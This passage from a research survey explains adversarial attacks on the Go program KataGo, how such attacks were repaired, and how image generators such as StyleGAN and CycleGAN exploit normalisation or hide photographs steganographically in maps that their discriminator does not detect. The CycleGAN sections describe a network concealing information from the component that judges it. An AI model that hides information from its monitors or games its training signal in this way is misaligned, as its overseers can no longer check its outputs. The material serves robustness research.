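Each layer of the network produces 256 grids of 19×19 activations, called *channels*. In layer 25, the activations for a ring and a broken ring were fairly similar. In layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though less strongly in the one where the ring was safe. They didn't stand out in the control pair, so an arbitrary change of stones doesn't produce the effect.

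The researchers also compared nine versions of the network on a ring position. Two of them had extra training on rings. The versions differed little in the early layers. The more recent of the two retrained versions began to diverge gradually after layer 11, and the difference became large at around layers 16 to 22. In layer 26, retraining changed the same channels as breaking the ring did. This makes it more likely that those channels are involved in the misjudgement.

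The results support part of Wu's explanation. The network responds specifically to closed rings, and the response becomes prominent only in later layers, as expected if information must first travel some distance. But the analysis doesn't show that any channel contains a liberty count, or that such a count grows with each lap around the ring. A running total should appear mainly along the stones of the ring, but the difference in layer 26 covers the whole board. These channels could therefore hold the result of a later computation, such as an estimate of who is winning. The researchers also warn that the fault may start earlier.

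The evidence is also correlational and comes from a few positions. A more direct test would vary the number of liberties on rings of different sizes and check whether any activations along the ring rise with each layer as the toy example predicts. Researchers could look for such a count by fitting simple formulas to the activations, as McGrath and colleagues did for chess concepts. They could then replace the suspect activations with those from a broken ring and see whether KataGo saves its stones.

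*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) investigated how Leela Zero evaluates ladders and found a very small set of components that cause its evaluations. Ladders, like rings, require the network to combine information from distant parts of the board. The study left open how the network counts liberties and suggested the ring attack as a useful place to look for the mechanism.

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) broke down KataGo's estimate of who is winning into the effects of particular combinations of stones. Relatively few combinations mattered, but most of those involved many stones, which makes them hard to interpret. A ring would also be hard to analyze this way, because removing any one of its stones opens it. In published work, nobody has yet traced a liberty count through KataGo's layers, so Wu's explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

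## Attempts to repair the Go programs

Wang and colleagues stopped their first adversary with a patch that keeps KataGo from passing too early, but nobody has found an equally simple fix for the ring attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (preprint 2024, AAAI 2025), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three broader repairs. One adds positions from the ring attack to KataGo's training, another alternates between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, and the third replaces the convolutional network with a transformer. Each repaired program beat the original ring adversary in nearly every game when it used a moderate amount of search, but still lost often to a new adversary trained against it.

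The researchers judged the repairs by three standards. A program shouldn't make game-losing mistakes that an ordinary human player would avoid, training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of compute, and more search should quickly reduce its losses. The second standard is limited because a copy of a program wins half its games against the original, so reaching a 50% win rate never has to take more compute than training the program did.

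Training costs below are again in days on one V100 processor. An adversary's total includes the earlier adversaries from which its training started.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions with a ring attack already under way. KataGo plays both sides from there, so the games provide training data on which rings survive. Online players found more kinds of ring, and the share of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a percent.

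After adversarial training, the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' project website. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, and it won 47% of games when the network searched with 4,096 visits per move. The retrained adversary built its ring near the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

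Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on two later networks. The table shows how often the new ring adversary won each time.

| KataGo network | Against 4,096 visits | Against more search | Adversary's total training cost, compared with KataGo's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) | 9% |

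The rising win rates don't prove that KataGo became more vulnerable, because the adversaries differed too. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained against that network.

Between those two networks, Wu added positions from the latest attacks to the training games. The adversary that had won 65% of games against the December network won only 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older adversary to the May 2024 network using 293 days of computation, 0.7% of the 41,511 days used to train KataGo. The adapted adversary attacked with a larger, oblong ring.

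Added positions may at least have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network put nearly the same shape inside its ring every time, while the original adversary had varied the shape more. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had carried out the first ring attack by hand, also found this version of the attack hard to copy. After more than 20 failed attempts, he beat KataGo at 512 visits by combining the last threat to the ring with an attack on other valuable stones. The oblong ring was much easier, and he beat the December 2023 network with it on his third try, at 4,096 visits.

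### A gift of two stones

The December 2023 network had another weakness that did not involve rings. To encourage a new kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues started training one adversary from an early version of the original adversary, before it had learned to build rings. The new adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones without getting anything in return. After 6% as much training as KataGo, it won 91% of its games against KataGo using 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 at which that network becomes superhuman.

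The attack depends on two features of Go. A group is safe once it encloses two separate gaps, called *eyes*, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. To prevent endless repetition, most rule sets also include a *superko rule*, which forbids moves that recreate an earlier position. A position counts as repeated under *positional* superko if the stones are in the same places, and under *situational* superko only if it is also the same player's turn.

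Suppose KataGo plays White and has a single stone inside a black group that is about to die. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. White places a second stone beside the first. This is the gift.
2. Black captures both with one stone.
3. White wants to capture that stone in return, which would leave one white stone on the board, exactly as before the gift.
4. Positional superko forbids the recapture because the board would repeat. Black uses the next move to complete a second eye, and the group lives.

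The gift is pointless even under situational superko, which allows White to recapture. The recapture restores the earlier board with Black to move, as if White had passed. Under positional superko, the same gift can lose White a large area.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project website, describes a game in which this happened twice. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept making similar offers. At move 263 the adversary formed one eye at the top of the board, which made any further gift there dangerous. KataGo gave away two stones at move 344, and three moves later the adversary had its second eye. A similar gift on the left at move 366 decided the game, which the adversary won by 10.5 points.

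### A rule that the network receives but doesn't use

KataGo's input includes the superko rule in force and a grid of the moves that rule currently forbids. When KataGo chooses whether to make the gift, the grid doesn't yet mark the forbidden recapture, which is still two moves away. The network has to infer the danger from the rule and the position.

The network apparently doesn't account for the superko rule in positions like these. When Wu examined its outputs without search, its predictions stayed the same after he changed the rule. Both the move probabilities and the estimate of who was winning were wrong.

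Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape used in the attack also comes up fairly often in normal games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. The rule can therefore be ignored in nearly all of the network's examples.

A rough calculation shows how little training would punish this. Suppose the rule reverses the result in one position out of 10,000, and a network that ignores it confidently predicts a win (1) there instead of a loss (−1). With the squared error that AlphaZero uses, the mistake costs

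(−1 − 1)² = 4

in that position, but only 4 / 10,000 = 0.0004 on average. An improvement that reduced the error by 0.001 in every position would lower the average more than learning the rule would.

The chess program without repetition planes, described earlier, fails because its input lacks the information it needs. KataGo's input does distinguish the two rules, so checking the input format would not reveal the problem. The information is lost somewhere inside the network, or at least has no effect on the output.

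Search can make up for this because KataGo's search follows the actual rules and the disaster is only two or three moves away, whereas in a ring attack the capture can be many moves away. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits. Pelrine carried out the attack by hand when KataGo used a single visit, but several attempts failed when it used 256 and 512. He suspects that KataGo has to rate the gift highly enough to play it without examining what follows. That requires carefully balancing the values of moves all over the board.

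After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the gift adversary won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. This result doesn't show whether the network had learned to use the superko rule or just to avoid the gift under every rule, which would not weaken its play. Researchers could test this by changing the rule in the network's input just after a gift, when the rule determines whether the black group lives, and checking whether the predictions change.

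The attack also shows that a network can have a weakness even if an adversary fails to exploit it. The gift adversary never beat the undefended June 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. Yet when Wu tested older KataGo networks on positions from the attack, they misjudged those positions too. The adversary failed because it had learned to set up the position against only one opponent.

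### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people finding new attacks and writing down positions. In their second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated the process, starting with the June 2022 network and the original ring adversary. Each round had two stages:

1. The victim trained on a mixture of games, 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82% against itself. The self-play games were there to preserve its ordinary skill.
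2. The researchers froze the improved victim and trained the adversary against it, until the adversary won most games at a chosen level of search or its computing budget ran out.

In each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. However, it rarely reached 100%, and it remained vulnerable when it searched very little. It also became slightly weaker at normal Go, losing 66% of games to the original June 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits.

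Finding new attacks took about 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Across the nine rounds, the adversary's training took 5,114 days of computation and the victim's took 282. In three of the later rounds, the adversary made little progress except when the victim used the weakest search. The victims from those rounds were still vulnerable, however, since the adversary from the ninth round could also beat them.

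The final victim never trained against the ninth adversary. According to the researchers' summary, that adversary beat the victim in 90% of games after 26% as much training as the victim had. It won less often when the victim searched heavily, so the 90% presumably applies to a victim that searched less than those in the table below. The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims.

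| Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Cost, compared with the victim's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| "Atari" | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| "Stall" | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The victim's cost here includes KataGo's original training and all the adversaries used in the defence.

The "atari" adversary is named after the Go term for stones that the opponent could capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in that state and encourages the victim to build a long ring out of *bamboo joints*. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them. If the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect through the other, so the joint is normally a strong connection. Finally, the adversary threatens to split one of these joints. The victim could save itself by capturing any of several stones, but it defends the joint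 instead. Defending the joint fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

The "stall" adversary passes on its first few moves and then builds a ring of its own. Both attacks fail against a victim that searches heavily. The adversaries normally search a little more than a victim with 512 visits, but that isn't the only reason they win. The "atari" adversary still won 13% of its games with no search at all, and the "stall" adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

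More training might or might not have made either adversary effective against heavy search. The original ring adversary made little progress for several hundred days of computation before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. The researchers therefore don't treat the low win rates at 4,096 visits as proof of safety, especially since the ninth adversary won often at that level.

Every adversary in the nine rounds captured a ring. The adversaries varied the ring's size and position and, most of all, the group inside it. These variations are minor to a human, and a player who knows how to beat one can beat them all, usually by capturing the inner group in time. The victim evidently learned something narrower than the general fact that a ring can be captured.

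Wu argues that ring fights come in too many kinds to cover one by one. The ring may be large or small, with or without an eye. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and each group involved can have a different number of liberties. Even ten independent yes-or-no features would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and an adversary stops exploring once it finds one that works. Ordinary fights have just as many combinations, but self-play provides enough examples of them for a network to generalise, while rings appear too rarely for that.

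### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defence tested the other half of Wu's explanation, that a convolutional network's running totals of liberties go wrong around a loop. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a *vision transformer*, a type of network designed for images. It divides the board into patches of 2×2 points, or 100 patches once the 19×19 board has an extra row and column. Leaving out some details, each layer updates patch i by

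new patch i = old patch i + wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + … + wᵢ₁₀₀v₁₀₀

Here vⱼ is information from patch j, and the weights wᵢⱼ depend on the contents of both patches. A single layer can therefore connect opposite sides of a ring, while 3×3 convolutions need many layers to do so. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the research, gives this as a reason to expect a transformer to handle rings better.

The transformer used the same inputs and outputs as KataGo. It learned entirely from its own games, first with 4 layers, then 8 and finally 16, which took 563 days in total. The researchers estimate that it plays at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and above that level with 65,536. The project page *Vision transformer* reports that it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening that had also troubled early versions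 of KataGo. Wu had fixed that weakness in KataGo by adding positions to its training, but the transformer trained without them.

The original ring adversary, which had never played a transformer, beat this one in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The further training took 409 days of compute, nearly three quarters of the amount used to train the transformer, and the adversary's total was more than four times the transformer's. But Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits by hand, and found this easier than the attacks on KataGo.

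The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of fading as the program improved. A small convolutional network trained in the same way became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may be slightly more robust at a given strength. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this convolutional network, so it wasn't exploiting something peculiar to transformers.

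These results rule out convolution as a necessary cause of the weakness. Wu could still be right about how KataGo misjudges rings, since two kinds of network could make the same mistake by different means. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* who had suspected convolutions conceded that he seemed to have been wrong, but thought that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. A transformer can use distant information directly, but it could still learn to pass totals from patch to patch. The other part of Wu's explanation, the rarity of rings in self-play, applies to both designs.

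The transformer's sixteen layers may be too few to trace a long ring and compare its liberties with those of the groups around it, but this is probably not the main problem, because the transformer also fails on small boards, where rings are shorter. Its adversary beat it on 13×13 boards, and the researchers constructed an 11×11 position that it misjudged. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the unbroken ring correctly.

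A slightly deeper network is therefore an unpromising fix, though the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper one or a different design could work. They mention that a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers was more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable. They now suspect that the vulnerability comes from self-play, or from deep learning more generally. The transformer experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it changed the network but kept the training method.

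### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a great deal since these tests. Its list of updates records a stronger network in March 2026 and a larger one in April, which the project began to use for self-play. In the summer, KataGo released its own transformer network, according to *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that had already adopted the network. AI Sensei reports stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

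Neither announcement mentions ring attacks, and the newest KataGo network on the researchers' website dates from May 2024. The researchers tested an older, smaller design because running the larger networks released that month would have required changes to their software. KataGo's official ratings don't show whether newer networks resist ring attacks, since the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which are unlikely to build rings on purpose.

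It is therefore unknown whether the 2026 networks still lose to ring attacks. They probably resist the published adversaries, as each new network did after Wu added the relevant positions. But every version tested so far lost to an adversary trained against it, and the earlier transformer gives no reason to expect the new design to be immune. Finding out would require training a new adversary against a current network.

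A human victory in July 2026 doesn't answer the question either. The Korea Times reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he received a two-stone handicap. Before the third game, this handicap was worth an estimated 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. Shin concentrated on territory, avoided aggressive fights and won that game by 11.5 points, so by that estimate KataGo made up seven points.

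Shin's last game had no sudden reversal like those in ring attacks, and the computer analysis never put his chance of winning below 95%. He had studied KataGo for months. The result is some indication of how far the best humans now are from the program in normal play, but it isn't evidence of an encoding exploit. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently, even with two extra stones.

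The following month, Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, made a claim much closer to the ring attack. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), quotes him as saying in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by playing stupidly. He said that researchers first beat them this way with a very weak program, and that humans then learned to play in the same confusing way and could supposedly win even after giving the program nine stones. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this flaw.

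The article contains no game records and doesn't identify the program or version that lost. Ke's account closely matches the work of Wang and colleagues, including Pelrine's win against a KataGo bot that had a nine-stone head start, so he may well have been retelling it. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible but untested, since DeepMind never released the program.

As general advice, "play stupidly" is wrong. Foolish-looking moves help only when they build a position that the particular program misjudges.

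## Image generators that hide information in their outputs and activations

Researchers have identified the encodings that two image generators exploited, whereas nobody has traced KataGo's misjudgement of rings to a particular operation in its network. StyleGAN put droplet-shaped flaws in its pictures until its designers replaced one step of its arithmetic, which removed the encoding it had exploited. CycleGAN, which turns aerial photographs into maps, hid details of each photograph in the map. Both systems consist of networks that compete during training, not agents that play games.

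### Generators and discriminators

Both systems are *generative adversarial networks*, a design introduced by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. In the basic version, a generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. A discriminator D receives a real or generated image and outputs the probability that it is real. The two networks take turns learning, with opposite aims for the same score:

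V = average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it. A discriminator that gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1 scores about −0.21. One that gives every image 0.5 scores about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that −1.39 is the lowest V the generator can reach against an ideal discriminator, and that it gets there only by reproducing the distribution of real images exactly. In practice, a discriminator misses some differences between real and generated images, and V doesn't penalise the generator for those.

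### How one spike can rescale everything else

StyleGAN, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2018, generates realistic faces at up to 1024×1024 pixels. Its layers produce *feature maps*, which are grids of activations like KataGo's channels. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) reports that most of its images contained a blob that looked like a water droplet. Even when the final image looked clean, the blob appeared in every feature map from about 64×64 resolution upwards and grew stronger as resolution increased.

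They traced the problem to *instance normalisation*. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, had proposed this step for networks that repaint a photograph in the style of a painting, so that the photograph's contrast wouldn't affect the result. It changes every value in a feature map to

new value = (old value − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that map for that image, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Batch normalisation, which AlphaZero uses, normally switches to stored averages after training. Instance normalisation always computes its statistics from the image being processed, so the generator can influence the divisor.

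StyleGAN's normalisation step discards each feature map's overall strength, so a faint pattern and the same pattern ten times as strong come out practically identical. StyleGAN then gives each map a new scale and offset, but it calculates these from the numbers that set the image's style, not from the map. Karras and colleagues hypothesise that the generator uses the droplet to carry information about strength past the normalisation. A large spike in one small spot dominates the map's standard deviation, which the step divides by, so the generator can control the scale of all the other values.

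For example, take a 64×64 map whose 4,096 values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and change one value to 640. The variance rises to about 1 + 640² / 4,096 = 101, so the standard deviation is about 10. Normalisation now divides everything by 10, and ordinary values shrink to about a tenth of their former size. For a spike of height h, the divisor is roughly

σ ≈ √(1 + (h / 64)²)

A spike of 111 therefore halves the ordinary values, and one of 320 divides them by about five. The generator can set the strength of a whole face this way, but it spoils one point, which later layers spread into a blob. This works only because the network can produce very large numbers, as the tic-tac-toe player did with its exponential output unit.

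### Replacing the normalisation

When Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation, the droplets disappeared and a standard measure of image quality improved slightly. But StyleGAN lets users combine the styles of different images by applying them at different layers, and a style may amplify a feature map tenfold or more. Without normalisation, the later layers couldn't handle the amplified feature maps.

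The researchers therefore introduced *demodulation*, which corrects for the expected size of the activations instead of their actual size. It first multiplies each weight w by the style's scale s for the corresponding input map, then divides by a total:

w′ = s · w

w″ = w′ / √(sum of w′² + ε)

The sum covers all the weights that feed one output map. Suppose there are two such weights, 0.6 and 0.8, and the style multiplies the first by 10. They become 6 and 0.8, and dividing both by 6.05 gives 0.99 and 0.13. If the inputs are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the output also has a standard deviation of 1. The formula doesn't include activations, so an activation spike of 640 can't change the divisor.

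This removed the droplets and kept control over the styles. The quality score (lower is better) fell from 4.40 to 4.39 for faces and from 3.27 to 3.04 for cars. The score for faces hardly changed even though a visible flaw was gone, so the measure is probably not very sensitive to droplets.

The rare images without a droplet also support the hypothesis. About one StyleGAN image in a thousand lacked the droplet, and these images were severely corrupted. In the example that Karras and colleagues show, the facial features were too strong at the resolution where the droplet should have formed. They overshot at the next resolution, and several stray droplets followed. One would expect this if the later layers depended on a spike to keep the other values small.

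It is still puzzling that the discriminator didn't eliminate such a visible flaw. If the hypothesis is right, the droplet lowered the generator's score, but the score would have been even lower without it.

### Were the droplets an accident?

Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, offer a different explanation. StyleGAN adds random noise at every layer to vary fine details. They suggest that the noise occasionally produces a few very large values in the background, which training controls less tightly than the face. Later layers pass these values on, and instance normalisation makes them more prominent. If a fraction α of a map has values far larger than the rest, those values average about

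√((1 − α) / α)

after normalisation. That is 64 for a single point in a 64×64 map, but only 3 for a facial feature that covers a tenth of it. Normalisation doesn't change the ratio between two deviations from the mean within a map. But the next layer combines several maps, and there the spot is much stronger than the facial features from the others.

When the researchers changed only the noise, the droplet moved and the face stayed almost the same. They also trained versions of StyleGAN that each undid one of the changes StyleGAN had made to its predecessor. The droplets remained when they removed the noise, removed the style adjustments or used a different set of faces. They disappeared only when *pixel normalisation* replaced instance normalisation. Pixel normalisation divides the values at each location by their typical size across all the maps, so a spike can rescale only its own location.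 This change made the images worse, but a learned mixture of the two normalisations removed the droplets without much loss of quality.

Droplets also formed without noise, so noise isn't necessary for them, although it affects where they appear. Their change in position fits either explanation, because a spike anywhere in the background can rescale the face equally well. Both explanations also predict that pixel normalisation would help.

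The corrupted images support Karras and colleagues' explanation, because if the droplet were an accidental blemish, images without it should look better. However, something else may have caused both the corruption and the missing droplet. A more direct test would be to change the height of the spike in a trained generator and measure whether the face becomes stronger or weaker.

### A photograph hidden in a map

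*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two kinds of image without being trained on matched pairs. One generator, F, turns aerial photographs into maps, and another, G, does the reverse. Each has a discriminator that judges whether its images look real.

The discriminators alone would accept any realistic map for any photograph. Training therefore also penalises differences between an image and its reconstruction after a round trip:

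cycle loss = average of |G(F(photo)) − photo| + average of |F(G(map)) − map|

Zhu and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the discriminators' scores. The loss is meant to make the map match the photograph, but an ordinary map leaves out details such as roof colours and tree positions, so it isn't enough to recover the original photograph exactly.

Faint variations in the map can satisfy both requirements. A 256×256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers. If each one could be slightly higher or lower, the image could hold about 25 kilobytes of hidden data, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

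Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps and found hidden information in nearly every map it produced. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something ordinary.) One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked solid grey in the generated map, yet G, the network that turns maps back into photographs, restored the dots perfectly. When the researchers increased the contrast in apparently blank parts of the generated map, they found a fine texture that a real map lacked.

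They then added random noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photographs almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, fine detail, not in the visible streets and buildings.

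To study the code, the researchers pasted a tree onto a field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees, so small hidden signals can be added together with little interference. Each change extended far beyond its tree, though G could still restore a tree when the researchers masked the distant parts. Adding one of these changes to an unrelated map didn't reliably produce a tree, so the code depends on the rest of the image.

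### A partner that learns to be fooled

Chu and colleagues also showed that the hidden signal works like an adversarial example. They chose a target photograph, started from an unrelated map and adjusted the map's pixels step by step to bring G's output closer to the target. Changes too faint to see made G produce the target from almost any map.

CycleGAN's training has an effect similar to the panda example, except that F learns to make the changes. Unlike the fixed classifier in that example, G is also learning, and it improves its own score by responding to the hidden signal. As training went on, smaller changes were enough to produce a target photograph. G therefore helps make the hidden signal work, but its sensitivity to small changes also lets an outsider control what it produces.

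StyleGAN's generator exploits its own normalisation, so the effect comes from one operation in its layers. In CycleGAN, one generator, F, exploits the other generator G's learned sensitivity to detail that the discriminator doesn't penalise. The cycle loss rewards that sensitivity, so replacing a single operation in F wouldn't necessarily help.

### Making it harder to hide information

In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) found the same problem in two other translation systems, UNIT and a version of MUNIT to which they had added a cycle loss. They think the discriminator misses the hidden signal because it never sees a real and a generated version of the same scene.

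One defence adds noise to the translated image before it is translated back, which disrupts the faint hidden signal during training. Another adds a discriminator that is shown an original image and its reconstruction side by side and trained to tell which is which.

Replacing each colour in a translated image with the nearest one from the standard palette measured how much CycleGAN still relied on hidden information. The replacement erases faint variations, so the reconstruction gets worse if it depended on them. The table shows the increase in reconstruction error and the accuracy of the translations. The street scenes are video-game images that the system turns into maps of labelled objects.

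| Training | Street scenes: added error | Street scenes: accuracy | Aerial photos: added error | Aerial photos: accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original CycleGAN | 27.4 | 22.6% | 21.8 | 23.3% |
| With noise | 9.2 | 24.0% | 12.3 | 24.2% |
| With extra discriminator | 11.4 | 23.7% | 7.5 | 24.1% |

Both defences reduced the hiding considerably but improved accuracy only a little. Three of the four defended versions also gave the cycle loss less weight, which weakens the training pressure to hide information and may explain some of the reduction. The fourth, the noise defence on aerial photographs, kept the loss weights unchanged, and the added error still fell from 21.8 to 12.3.

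Hidden signals also appeared when the system translated between images of two actors performing the same movements. Neither actor's images are obviously more detailed than the other's, so a difference in detail can't be the only cause.

*High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports less success with other disruptions. Flipping, rotating or recolouring the intermediate image didn't stop a face editor from hiding information. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the pictures lacked fine detail. Chu and colleagues had suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels so that the network could store the missing information openly, which would reduce the need to hide it in the picture.

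### Spikes in later networks

Droplets also appeared in an image translator that used instance normalisation. *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) proposes limiting the scale and offset applied after the normalisation. In networks that restore damaged images, activations can grow extremely large during training. *Analyzing the Training Dynamics of Image Restoration Transformers* (2025) interprets this growth as a way for the network to bypass a related normalisation step, and prevents it by replacing that step.

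The most detailed evidence comes from language models. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a few activations that are enormous for almost every word. These models divide each word's activations by their typical size, then multiply them by learned weights. The weights for the enormous activations are tiny, for example 0.006 compared with an average of about 1. The enormous activations therefore shrink all the others through the division but contribute little themselves, much as in the StyleGAN hypothesis.

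The researchers trained versions of a model with 2 billion weights. Lower prediction error is better.

| Version | Largest activation | Prediction error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 100 | – | training failed |
| Normalisation layers replaced by a tanh function | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gates in the attention layers | 2,800 | 1.957 |
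| Gates there and after normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

A gate is a small learned component that scales activations directly. With gates, the model relied less on huge activations and predicted slightly better, whereas capping the activations or removing the normalisation made its predictions worse. This training involved no discriminator or opponent, so a network can learn to exploit its own normalisation without competition.

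## Why training against opponents leaves these weaknesses

Training against opponents can leave weaknesses in an agent, even though an opponent that finds one wins more often and so gives the agent an incentive to defend against it. The cases so far suggest five explanations. The agent may meet too few kinds of opponent, or the game may contain cycles in which each strategy beats one rival and loses to another. The agent may rely on cues that an opponent can manipulate, or on a shortcut that works only in common situations. Finally, a programmer may have chosen a format that fails outside the expected range. Several of these can apply to the same defeat, but they imply different ways to prevent the next one.

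### Too few kinds of opponent

In self-play, a network learns only from the situations that it and closely related networks create, so training doesn't correct its behaviour in other situations. If this narrow coverage causes these weaknesses, a similar network should handle the missing situations without difficulty once it trains on them.

Wang and colleagues report that, shortly before the end of games in which KataGo passed prematurely, its score predictions had a mean squared error of 49,742, compared with 3.18 for the adversary's. The adversary's network was much smaller but had trained on such games, so KataGo probably lacked examples of them rather than network capacity.

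Self-play can also stop producing useful opponents. Gleave and colleagues point out that two agents may settle into a local equilibrium, where no small change to either policy helps but a very different policy would win. The researchers trained their adversaries from random weights, so the adversaries could differ greatly from the victim's usual opponent.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't make an agent fail. The simulated wrestlers and the runner almost never lost to random or motionless opponents, although they hadn't trained against either. Gaps in training coverage also don't easily explain KataGo's failures with rings, which do occur in self-play, though rarely. New ring attacks kept working after Wu added ring positions to the training games. The coverage explanation is still hard to refute, because one can always reply that he added the wrong positions.

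He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022), in *Does DQN really learn?*, tested whether more varied opponents help, using Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They trained deep Q-networks, the type of agent that Kujur used in poker, in three ways:

- The standard agent played only the game's built-in opponent. It learned a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the screen that this opponent couldn't return.
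- The "Pool" agent played randomly chosen earlier copies of itself from a pool of five, and added a new copy every 250,000 steps.
- Each "Chainer" agent played only its immediate predecessor. Once it averaged more than 15 points over ten matches, it became the opponent for the next agent. The first opponent in the chain was a standard agent.

New adversaries reached the maximum score of 21 against the standard agent within about a million steps. The later Pool and Chainer agents were harder to beat, even though they had trained for little more than half as long as the standard agent.

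The researchers then used *linear probes*, like those McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero's activations. Each probe used the 512 activations of an agent's final layer to predict where the ball would reach the agent's side of the screen, which is 82 pixels high. The last column below shows the root mean squared error.

| Training | Variation explained (R²) | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
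|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.41 | 277 | 16.6 pixels |
| Pool | 0.55 | 212 | 14.6 pixels |
| Chainer | 0.57 | 202 | 14.2 pixels |

He and colleagues compare these errors with about 1,600 for random guessing, which makes every probe look very accurate. However, R² is defined as

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the landing position)

so the variance must be about 470. A formula that always guessed the average position would therefore miss by about 22 pixels. The Chainer probe improves on that by seven or eight pixels, and on the standard agent's probe by only about two and a half. The paper gives no margins of error, and the probes cover only one agent of each kind.

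The results fit the coverage explanation, but they don't show that better activations made the agents harder to beat. An agent that ends most rallies with a kill shot has less need to predict where the next ball will land. The probes also compare agents that trained against different opponents. Testing whether an adversary disrupts an agent's activations would require probing the same agent against several opponents.

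### Strategies that beat each other in a cycle

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why practice against oneself may not lead to general improvement. They describe a game by a function such as

φ(v, w) = P(v beats w) − ½

which is positive when agent v is the favourite against agent w. The game is *transitive* if each agent has a rating f and the result depends only on the difference:

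φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a *cyclic* game, every agent's advantages and disadvantages cancel out on average. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

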